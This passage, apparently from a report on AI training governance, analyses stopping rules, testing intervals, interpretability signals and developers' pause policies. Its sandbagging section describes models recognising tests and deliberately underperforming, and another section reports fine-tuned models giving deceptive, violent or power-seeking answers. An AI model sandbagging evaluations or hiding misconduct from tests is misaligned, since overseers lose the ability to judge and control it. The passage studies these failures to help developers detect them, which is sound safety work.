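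With moderate noise in the data, the program detected the doubled rate within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. When the researchers raised the noise from half the usual level to four times that level, detection took about four times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated.

A delay of two to three months is probably too long for halting a run. At the doubled rate, the leading models' time horizon would double in two months and almost triple in three. A large pretraining run takes only weeks or months, so the run that started the acceleration could end before the method detected it. The method also relies on scores from many separate models, and a model still in training would usually contribute none. It is better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to start the next run. A developer could apply the method to its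 own checkpoints, which are available much more often, but Ho and colleagues did not test this. Checkpoints from one run also share a design and training data, so they provide less independent evidence than separate models.

The method gives many false alarms as well. When nothing had accelerated, the program still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a real acceleration is under way, and the program would detect it 90% of the time. The chance that an alarm is real is then

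(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 21%

The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. In the historical data, they found that capability growth sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. This was a 1.95-fold increase, so an alarm set to go off at a doubling would not have gone off. METR's time horizons suggest a similar change in 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a doubled rate of progress in its capability threshold for AI systems that dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' normal progress in one year, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. The baseline is the fastest progress the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research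 caused much of the increase. A trend line cannot show this, because a large purchase of chips could produce the same curve. The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, so the company could act before the trend is visible, but it would then be relying on a forecast.

### A stopping rule in numbers

To stop a particular run, a developer has to detect a particular ability in time. The example that follows is an invented illustration and not any developer's policy. A company measures how often its model succeeds at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and considers the model too dangerous once it succeeds half the time. The success rate is

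p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bx))

where x is the number of doublings of effective compute beyond the danger line (negative before the line) and b is the steepness of the curve. Each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^b, which is about 2.7 if b = 1 and about 20 if b = 3.

| Effective compute, relative to the danger line | Success rate if b = 1 | Success rate if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 4.7% | 0.01% |
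| One quarter | 12% | 0.2% |
| One half | 27% | 4.7% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |

The company halts training if a test shows a success rate of at least q, the alarm level. Setting p(x) equal to q and solving for x shows that the model reaches this level L doublings before the danger line, where

L = ln((1 − q) / q) / b

If q is 10%, L is about 2.2 doublings when b = 1 and 0.73 when b = 3, so compute can still grow 4.6-fold in the first case but only 1.66-fold in the second.

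The company tests only at intervals, and a test may not bring out everything the model can do. Let s be the interval between tests and g the elicitation gap, both in doublings. A gap of one doubling means that the model scores only as well as a fully elicited model with half the effective compute. The test score then reaches q only L − g doublings before the danger line. At least one test is certain to fall within that stretch if

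s + g ≤ L

With b = 1 and no gap, a test at every fourfold increase is enough, because a fourfold increase is two doublings, which is less than the L of 2.2. With b = 3, the warning stretch covers only 0.73 of the two doublings between tests. If the tests are equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the danger line, they miss the warning in about 63% of cases, and by the next test the model is already too dangerous. To be certain of a warning, the company would have to test at every 1.66-fold increase.

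A gap of one doubling shortens the safe interval for b = 1 to about 2.3-fold. For b = 3 no interval is short enough, because the gap alone is larger than L. Even if the company tested every hour, the model would cross the danger line before its score reached the 10% alarm level. Lowering the alarm level to 1% would raise L to about 1.5 doublings, so testing at every 1.45-fold increase would be enough.

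However, if the true success rate were 1%, the company would need about 300 attempts per test for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The lower alarm level could also halt training much too early. If b turned out to be 1 and there was no gap, the model would reach the alarm level with about one twenty-fourth of the compute needed to reach the danger line.

The main difficulty is that the company doesn't know b before the model begins to succeed, and abilities that appear suddenly have steep curves. It could estimate b from harmless tasks that need similar skills, or assume the steepest curve it has seen so far. Neither would help with an ability that went from almost nothing to full strength between one checkpoint and the next. The company must also use judgement in choosing the danger line, because an attacker who can try thousands of times may do great harm with a model that succeeds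 only 1% of the time.

### The intervals in developers' policies

In 2023 Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also promised tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set its warning thresholds so that a model would reach them at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before the level of real concern. This margin is 1.5 times the fourfold testing interval, and that extra factor of 1.5 has to cover the elicitation gap and any training that continues during the tests.

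The policy included a provisional alarm for autonomous action. Its tasks would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the alarm went off if it passed at least half the tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, the model would typically reach this point at a success rate of about 6.7% per try, because

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

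In the worked example, the success rate reaches 6.7% a factor of 6.2 before the danger line if b = 1, which is close to Anthropic's intended margin, but only a factor of 1.8 before it if b = 3. The same alarm therefore leaves less margin the more suddenly an ability grows.

By 2025 Anthropic required a full assessment if a model showed a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky subjects, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It counted these improvements in months because it had no better way to measure their effect. Estimates by Ho and colleagues for three families of Meta's Llama models imply that a fourfold increase in compute adds roughly as much capability as the leading models gain in four to six months.

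Anthropic aimed to finish each assessment within about a month. If a 100-day run continues during a 30-day assessment that starts on day 50, compute grows by a factor of 1.6, or 0.68 doublings. This delay belongs on the left-hand side of the inequality with s and g, and for b = 3 it would use up nearly all of L by itself. A developer who expects a steep curve should therefore pause the run during each test. For a model just below a threshold, Anthropic's policy allowed the official responsible for the policy to limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

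OpenAI's first framework promised tests at every twofold increase during training runs, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (thezvi). Anthropic had suggested the same interval for higher levels of risk. In the worked example, testing at every twofold increase still misses the warning in about 27% of cases if b = 3.

Any rule based on multiples of compute has an awkward effect within a single run. Suppose the 100-day run uses four times as much compute as the last model, at a constant speed and with the same methods. It passes the last model's level on day 25, and developers have no experience with models at the levels it reaches after that.

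| Test at every | Test days, from day 25 onwards |
|---|---|
| Fourfold increase | 25, 100 |
| Twofold increase | 25, 50, 100 |
| 1.66-fold increase | 25, 42, 69, and the end of the run |

Under the fourfold rule, the developer would next test the model when training finished. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed making the intervals between tests exponentially shorter once training compute passes 10²² FLOP. Training would stop automatically if tests showed a discontinuity, or if early results suggested that the model would far exceed the best existing ones. He also wanted an absolute limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Frequent tests late in training would protect a developer who had underestimated b, and would cover the period when the model is most likely to do something new.

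Hillebrandt also suggested trying any new algorithm or dataset at a small scale first, for example with 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the small model is much better than expected, the large one probably will be too. This test takes little compute, but it would miss techniques that help only large models, as step-by-step prompting did. His fixed limits also lose their meaning as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no change to fiftyfold. At the sixfold rate, after three years about 5 × 10²³ FLOP would achieve what once took 10²⁶ FLOP.

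### Tests that show less than a model can do

The elicitation gap has several causes. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test of a skill it has. A mid-training checkpoint has not yet had the fine-tuning that would make its skills usable. In 2023 Anthropic planned to fine-tune such checkpoints before testing them and to use elicitation methods close to its best, but acknowledged that nobody could establish a true upper limit on what a model can do. Its 2025 policy required tests on models without the safety training that might hide a skill, and accounted for attackers who might steal the weights and fine-tune the model.

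Testing more often cannot make up for a large enough gap between a model's measured and actual capability. For example, a company that tested the PaLM models on Web of Lies with only the ordinary prompt could have scaled up to the largest model without triggering an alarm.

Evaluation awareness can add to the gap. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It would also need a reason to do so, such as a goal that is easier to achieve if training continues. This gap could grow with capability, because more capable models are better at spotting tests. If each doubling of compute added half a doubling to the gap, the test scores would rise as though b were half its true value, and the company would choose intervals that were too long. If each doubling of compute added a full doubling to the gap, the scores would not rise at all.

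Hillebrandt notes that a break in a capability curve might be a sign of sandbagging. A developer could check whether a model's loss on relevant text keeps falling while its test scores stall, though poor prompting could produce the same pattern. The developer could also fine-tune the model on the test task and reward success, which trains against deliberate failure but works only if the developer can check the answers. Arguments that rest on a model's conduct have the opposite problem, because a model that knows it is being tested can pass by behaving well. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says that it expects to be able to make a strong case that its systems won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, but that it cannot guarantee this for a technology that may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

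### Gains that training compute does not show

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a United States executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 used 10²⁶. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such thresholds rest on the assumption that capability comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. They become less reliable when developers improve models through reasoning instead, because the compute count may leave out the source of the improvement.

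Reinforcement learning can produce a large gain in capability for little compute. If a developer follows pretraining with reinforcement learning that uses a tenth as much compute, total compute grows by only 0.14 doublings. No rule based on raw compute would trigger another test, even if the model had learned to plan an attack, notice its mistakes and try again. Longer reasoning after training adds nothing to training compute, yet the same weights might fail a task when the model can write 1,000 tokens before it answers and succeed when it can write 100,000.

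Ho and colleagues report that a forecast based on the trend up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year, probably because developers adopted reasoning models. All the models that advanced the frontier after that were reasoning models.

Effective compute can reflect such gains if developers measure it on the finished system. However, the definition in Anthropic's 2025 policy compares performance with that of a pretrained model, and the company planned to track effective compute during pretraining. A stopping rule would have to treat reinforcement learning as a separate stage with its own tests. Developers would also need to test the model with as much reasoning time and as many tools as a determined user could give it, and test again whenever those limits rose.

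### False alarms

Testing more often produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, ten tests have a 40% chance of at least one. Hillebrandt suggests a statistical correction for this. Developers can also test in two stages, as Anthropic proposed in 2023, starting with a quick multiple-choice test and running a slower, more thorough one only if the model scores high. If the quick test wrongly flags 38% of safe models and the thorough test wrongly confirms 5% of those, fewer than 2% of safe models cause an unnecessary halt. A dangerous model that the quick test misses never reaches the thorough one, so the quick test should be easy to trigger.

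Anthropic's 2023 policy also set out what the company would do after an alarm. If the safeguards for the next level of risk were ready, training could continue once they were active. If not, the company would pause and investigate. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If it had already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. If the alarm had been too sensitive, the company would write new tests and then resume training.

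The last provision is needed because some alarms will be false, but it leaves the judgement to a company with a strong interest in resuming. The 2025 version required evidence of safety earlier. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This rule favours caution when a test is inconclusive, although the company's executives still decide whether the evidence is good enough.

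### A rule that tracks capability and alignment together

Since a rule based on capability alone will sometimes halt a safe model, it is tempting to include alignment in the measurement. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a capability-alignment ratio for systems that improve their own work. After each cycle of improvement, it is

ratio = (current quality − initial quality) / drift

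The drift is a weighted average of four differences between the model's current responses and its first ones. Meaning accounts for 38% of the weight, the statistical spread of responses for 29%, layout for 21% and vocabulary for 12%. A second version of the ratio uses only the changes since the previous cycle. The researchers suggest continuing if this ratio is high, and stopping or going back to an earlier version of the model if it is low or negative.

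The researchers tested the method on 189 tasks with an open model of 8 billion weights, prompting it over up to 20 cycles to improve its previous answer. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% on questions that test truthfulness. All 170 violations of the researchers' rules also occurred on the truthfulness tasks, and in 91 of them the model had made something up. Checking for violations separately was useful because it showed where improvement conflicted with honesty.

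The ratios are harder to trust. For programming, the average gain of 0.123 divided by the average drift of 0.320 is 0.38, but the paper reports 0.67. For truthfulness, the same calculation gives 0.07, but the paper reports 0.60. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but the paper doesn't explain such large differences. It also gives two different figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

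Drift is a poor measure of alignment, too. A model that replaces a false answer with a true one moves away from its first response, so its drift rises even though it has become more honest. A model that had begun to deceive people could keep its usual style and show little drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect misalignment present from the start, and that human oversight may fail with deceptive or very capable systems. The experiment improved answers through prompts without retraining the model, so it provides no evidence about how alignment changes during training.

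A more basic problem is that a leap in capability raises the ratio. Suppose one cycle improves quality by 0.05 and adds 0.10 of drift, for a ratio of 0.5. In the next cycle, quality and drift both rise by 0.40, so the ratio is 1.0. Under the rule, training would continue just when a developer worried about a sharp left turn would want to stop. The ratio is also the same when quality falls by 0.05 and drift falls by 0.10 as when both rise by those amounts.

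Sahoo and colleagues do set separate limits. The process halts if drift exceeds 0.44 or if a response breaks all the rules. It also halts if quality stops improving or seems likely to fall, but never because quality is improving too fast. A developer training a model would need a limit on capability growth that applied regardless of the alignment score, because in Soares's scenario that score stays good until after the leap in capability.

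## Watching a single training run from checkpoint to checkpoint

If an ability rises steeply, developers who use test scores to decide when to halt training may get no usable warning, however often they test. They might get an earlier warning by examining the network's internals, if the mechanism behind an ability forms before the ability shows in the model's behaviour. Researchers have looked for such early signs by examining many checkpoints from a single run, mostly in networks far smaller than a commercial language model.

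### Grokking and progress measures

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network with about 230,000 weights to add modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The run lasted 40,000 epochs, or complete passes through the training data.

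The network quickly memorised all the training sums, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". Anyone who tracked only test accuracy would have seen almost no progress for thousands of epochs, then a sudden gain.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as a position on a circle and adds by rotation. Leaving out the weight on each wave, its score for a possible answer c to the sum a + b is roughly

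score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five waves reach their peak of 1 at the correct answer, for a total of 5. One wave would not be enough, because at an answer that is 8 too high the wave with k = 14 still has a value of 0.998. But the other waves disagree there, and the total is only 1.4. When the researchers removed any one of the five waves from the network's output, its loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, its loss fell by 70%.

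This let them define two progress measures, quantities calculated from a network's internals that change smoothly while a mechanism forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five waves remain in the output, so it falls as the general solution improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums with the five waves removed. It rises as the network moves from memorising the sums to calculating the answers, because only the calculation relies heavily on the waves.

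| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400: the general solution forms | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general solution had been forming for about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. The drop came when the network shed its memorised answers. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, caused this because the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

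Nobody could have used those eight thousand epochs of warning during that run, because the researchers found the five waves by studying the finished network. They also say they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) shows how much the timing can vary among networks trained on three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97. A network with 315,000 weights grokked after about 157,000 steps with weak weight decay, and after about 25,000 with weight decay ten times as strong. A network with 2.2 million weights and the stronger weight decay had grokked by step 6,400. A developer who used the slowest of these runs to predict the fastest would have expected the change after about 25 times as many steps as it took.

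### Induction heads

Language models provide a case closer to practice. An attention head is a component that lets a network draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If a text mentions "Anna Kovacs" and later "Anna" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Anna" and makes the word that followed it, "Kovacs", more probable. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a copy of the previous one. The pair also works on random tokens, so it continues patterns in general rather than recalling memorised phrases.

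*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 language models through training. It measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th. If the loss is 3.4 on the 50th token and 3.0 on the 500th, the score is −0.4, and a more negative score means the model gains more from what it has read. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short phase change early in training, and most of the in-context learning appeared at the same time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens.

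Olsson and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the improvement by changing the models' design so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good causal evidence for small models, but the evidence for large ones was mainly correlational.

The heads and the ability appeared together, so detecting the finished heads would confirm the change but give little warning of it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in small networks, whose accuracy reached 99.99% after a sudden drop in loss. The roles of individual heads also changed during training, which complicates monitoring them. Early on, first-layer heads contributed directly to the network's answers. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the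 output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because second-layer heads had taken over.

Theory may eventually predict when induction heads will emerge. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified network on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would therefore make the head take about four times as long to emerge.

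### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) give the clearest case of an internal change that precedes an ability in a language model. They trained BERT-Base, a network of about 110 million weights that learns to fill in hidden words, and analysed the first 300,000 steps of a planned run of a million. At each checkpoint they measured how well the attention heads linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and tested whether the model preferred grammatical sentences to similar ungrammatical ones.

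The loss dropped steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000 in all the runs the researchers compared. Attention heads that specialised in grammatical links appeared abruptly at the start of the drop, but the model's scores on the grammar test began to rise sharply only in the later part. When the researchers penalised the specialised heads throughout training, the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. The heads were therefore a precondition for those abilities, and their appearance gave some advance notice.

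The notice was at most about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the planned run, and a live monitor would have used up part of it. The researchers defined a sudden change in a measure f as the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which compares the slope after t with the slope before it. If Δ is 5,000 steps, a developer has to train for another 5,000 steps before calculating the value at t. The measure also gave little indication of how good the model would be, since runs with stronger grammatical structure did not reliably have better abilities.

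### The local learning coefficient

Using any of these measures requires knowing what to look for. People working in developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's structure forms during training, have tried to find a measure that doesn't. Their main candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how freely the weights can change without increasing the loss.

Take a network with a single weight w and a minimum loss at w = 0. If the loss is w², it stays below 0.0001 while w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, w can range from −0.1 to 0.1, so the valley floor is ten times as wide. With many weights, researchers consider the volume V of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε becomes very small,

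V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a second geometric quantity, often equal to 1, in which case the last factor disappears. In words, the LLC measures how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard becomes stricter. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A low value means that many changes to the weights make no difference, so the LLC also serves as a measure of how complex the network's current solution is.

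No one can calculate this volume directly for a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead used the estimate

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of nearby settings − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training samples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. A program moves the weights around at random while keeping them close to the checkpoint. If nβ is 100 and the average loss nearby is 3.7, compared with 3.5 at the checkpoint, the estimate is 20. Strictly speaking, the LLC is defined only at a minimum, which a network in the middle of training has not reached, but the researchers obtained stable estimates when they kept the program close enough to the checkpoint.

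The reason to expect a signal comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. For an idealised learner that follows Bayes's rule, each candidate solution has a cost of approximately

n × loss + LLC × ln n

and the learner favours the solution with the lowest cost. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but an LLC 10 higher. The simple solution wins until n reaches about 9,100 samples, and then the learner switches. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) sets out the research method built on this idea: treat training as if it were such a learner, predict stages of development, and check the predictions in real networks. Gradient descent does not follow Bayes's rule, so the theory suggests where to look but does not guarantee that a real network will switch in this way.

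Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for matching changes in the network. In a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights they found:

| Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicting a token from the one before it |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | The supporting heads that induction heads need |
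| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together before step 6,500, when neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed any sign of it. This gave earlier warning than Olsson and colleagues' measure, but the researchers knew from the finished model which heads to examine.

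They also trained a network of about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and its LLC fell markedly. A test on typical inputs would have shown only the improvement. This is a small example of a skill generalising less far as training continues, and the LLC curve showed when this happened.

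Researchers have not yet shown that the LLC works as an alarm. Its stage boundaries come from the smoothed curve of a completed run, and a developer can't tell from a change in the curve what the network has learned. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up, and they do not claim that other networks develop in the same stages. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. A refined version can measure individual attention heads, and researchers used it to find a previously undescribed circuit in a two-layer network. However, it takes a lot of computation, and they have tried it only on toy models.

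### When misalignment appears during fine-tuning

Developers can apply the same approach to a model's behaviour. If emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task, develops later than the skill being trained, they could stop training after the model learns the skill and before the misalignment develops. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Arnold and Lörch divided the change in a model's behaviour during such training into parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

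Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the same order in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, which took about 40 steps, and trained a comparison model on secure code. At successive checkpoints they had the models complete 240 sentences that gave an opening for deception, violence or power-seeking, three times each, and another model scored the answers. They calculated how much of the insecure-coding skill a checkpoint had acquired as

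progress = (initial security score − current score) / (initial score − final score)

If the score for secure code starts at 80, ends at 20 and currently stands at 26, progress is 90%.

They trained nearly all the models twice with different random seeds. Misalignment appeared in seven of the runs. For each, they identified the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code:

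| Model | Weights | Last safe step, of about 40 | Skill acquired by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 671 billion | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 671 billion | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 235 billion | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 235 billion | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 32 | 100% |

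In five of the seven runs (71%), stopping at the safe checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. This is encouraging for efforts to halt training in time, because in these runs the useful ability came before the wider misconduct. But seven runs is a small sample, and even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 29% to 96%.

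"Safe" also has a weak meaning here. The researchers chose each checkpoint after the run, working backwards from the end, and counted it as safe if it did not differ from the comparison model by a statistically significant amount. Their test collects 720 completions per model, so if a model does something terrible once in 1,000 completions, the test has a 49% chance of missing it.

Stopping early worked much less well when the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average before they were 40% of the way through their learning, as measured by the training loss. In the 11 cases with a safe checkpoint, the model had done less than 90% of its learning by that point. Bad medical advice itself harms people, so learning the task was nearly the same as failing the alignment test. The wider spread to untruthful answers was easier to separate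 from learning the task, and early stopping avoided it in four of six cases with at least 90% of the learning done.

A model that looks safe at a checkpoint may have learned misconduct that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Schreiber and Goldstein told the stopped models to be malicious, evil or careless about security. Under these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the 52% to 53% of the fully trained version and well above the 21% to 27% of the comparison model. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for its comparison model and 74% for the fully trained version. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mainly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

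The models gained only a narrow skill, as in the earlier experiments on emergent misalignment. Stopping early works only if a model's misconduct shows up in tests.

### Obstacles to using these signals in a large run

As Barez and colleagues describe it, a working system would monitor a chosen quantity at each checkpoint, with an acceptable range and a response fixed in advance. If the quantity left that range, developers would intervene, for example by going back to an earlier checkpoint and changing the data, and then test whether the problem was gone. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

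Nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers study a mechanism after it has formed, design a measure for it and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. Developers could study one model and watch for the same signs in its successor, but the measures may not carry over. Networks can rearrange their internal representations even within a run, which makes a probe that works on one checkpoint less effective on another. A successor with a new design might also develop the ability through a different mechanism, which the old measure would miss.

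Results from small models may not carry over to large ones either. The grokking network saw the same 3,800 or so sums 40,000 times with strong weight decay, whereas a language model in pretraining sees far more data and repeats it far less. Barez and colleagues say that no study has shown that the numerical findings from grokking apply to large-scale pretraining. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment in both runs only for models with more than 200 billion weights. If they had tested only models of up to 120 billion, they would have concluded that insecure code does not reliably cause it. Their fine-tuning runs on large models lasted only about 40 steps, so they provide little evidence about what happens over months of training.

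A large run may also contain many transitions. In one theory, the quantisation model, a network's knowledge consists of many separate units, each learned abruptly. If a run acquired 10,000 such units in 100 days, an alarm that detected all of them would go off 100 times a day on average, and developers would need a way to tell which units mattered. An alarm that responded only to large changes could miss a small one that completed a dangerous skill.

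Short transitions are also hard to catch. Induction heads formed in a window of about 2.5 billion tokens. In a 100-day run on 10 trillion tokens at a constant speed, a window of that length would last 36 minutes. Developers would need about 4,000 evenly spaced checkpoints to have one in every such window, far more than they would get by testing at the intervals in their policies. Later transitions may be slower, and developers could take internal measurements that need little compute much more often than they could run full capability tests, but nobody knows how long a transition to a dangerous ability would take.

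Knowing how abilities form can help developers produce them sooner. Chen and colleagues found that suppressing the grammatical heads for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000, although the advantage faded in longer runs. A design change by Olsson and colleagues made in-context learning appear earlier. Xu's comparison shows which settings make a network generalise sooner. A laboratory could use any of these findings to train more capable models faster, which would leave less time for alignment research.

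The same knowledge can be used to hold an ability back, as Chen and colleagues did when they suppressed the grammatical heads throughout training. Whether publishing such research makes training safer therefore depends partly on who uses it first. A measure that only detects a transition is less useful to someone trying to speed one up than an explanation of what causes it, but it is also less useful to developers deciding what to change before they resume training.

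## Training halts promised and carried out

Starting in 2023, the leading AI developers published policies on when they would stop developing a model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training, mostly because something had already gone wrong and seldom because a capability had reached a preset level.

A halt to release keeps a model from customers, but the developer can keep training and using it internally. Only a halt to training can prevent a transition that happens in the laboratory. Internal use can also do harm by itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had not released the model behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

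### What the written policies require

An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set conditions for halting development as well as deployment if safeguards could not manage a model's risks. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, training near a threshold would stay paused until the safeguards for the next level were ready.

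Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped this promise. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, the company replaced its fixed tripwires with Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, meant to keep the public informed. Anthropic cited a "collective action problem", arguing that the world might end up less safe if one developer stopped to put protections in place while others kept training. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

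The change is defensible, since a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody. But a stopping rule is meant to settle the matter before that pressure arises. A condition about rivals also depends on the company's own view of its position. If several companies release comparable models within weeks of each other, none may ever judge that it has a significant lead, so the condition for pausing may never be met.

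OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a rule for halting training. A model at its "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at its "Critical" level needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
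- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI has to hold back the training of a Critical model until the safeguards exist, although it decides for itself when they are good enough. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union. The framework's risk procedures cover models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so they offer little guidance on a training run still in progress.

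The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. They could decide to halt training, but this provision does not require them to.

### The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

None of these policies makes one company stop because of what another has found. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme that would. It has five steps:

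1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and also stops work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop developing and deploying similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls. The others take similar precautions where they need them.
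5. Work resumes only when safety thresholds are met.

Besides pausing training, developers would stop deploying the model, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back research that could help others build one. Developers could not recall weights they had already published, so Alaga and Schuett want frontier developers to offer models only through an interface the developers control. They also advise companies to plan other work for the idle chips and to avoid promising release dates.

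They suggest the standard for resuming might be higher than the standard for stopping. Otherwise a developer whose model failed by one point could make a small repair, pass by one point and resume with almost the same model. But they don't specify either threshold or define "similar". A narrow definition would let a rival develop the same ability a month later, while a broad one could stop most of the industry because of one test.

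The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in who has power over the developers:

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
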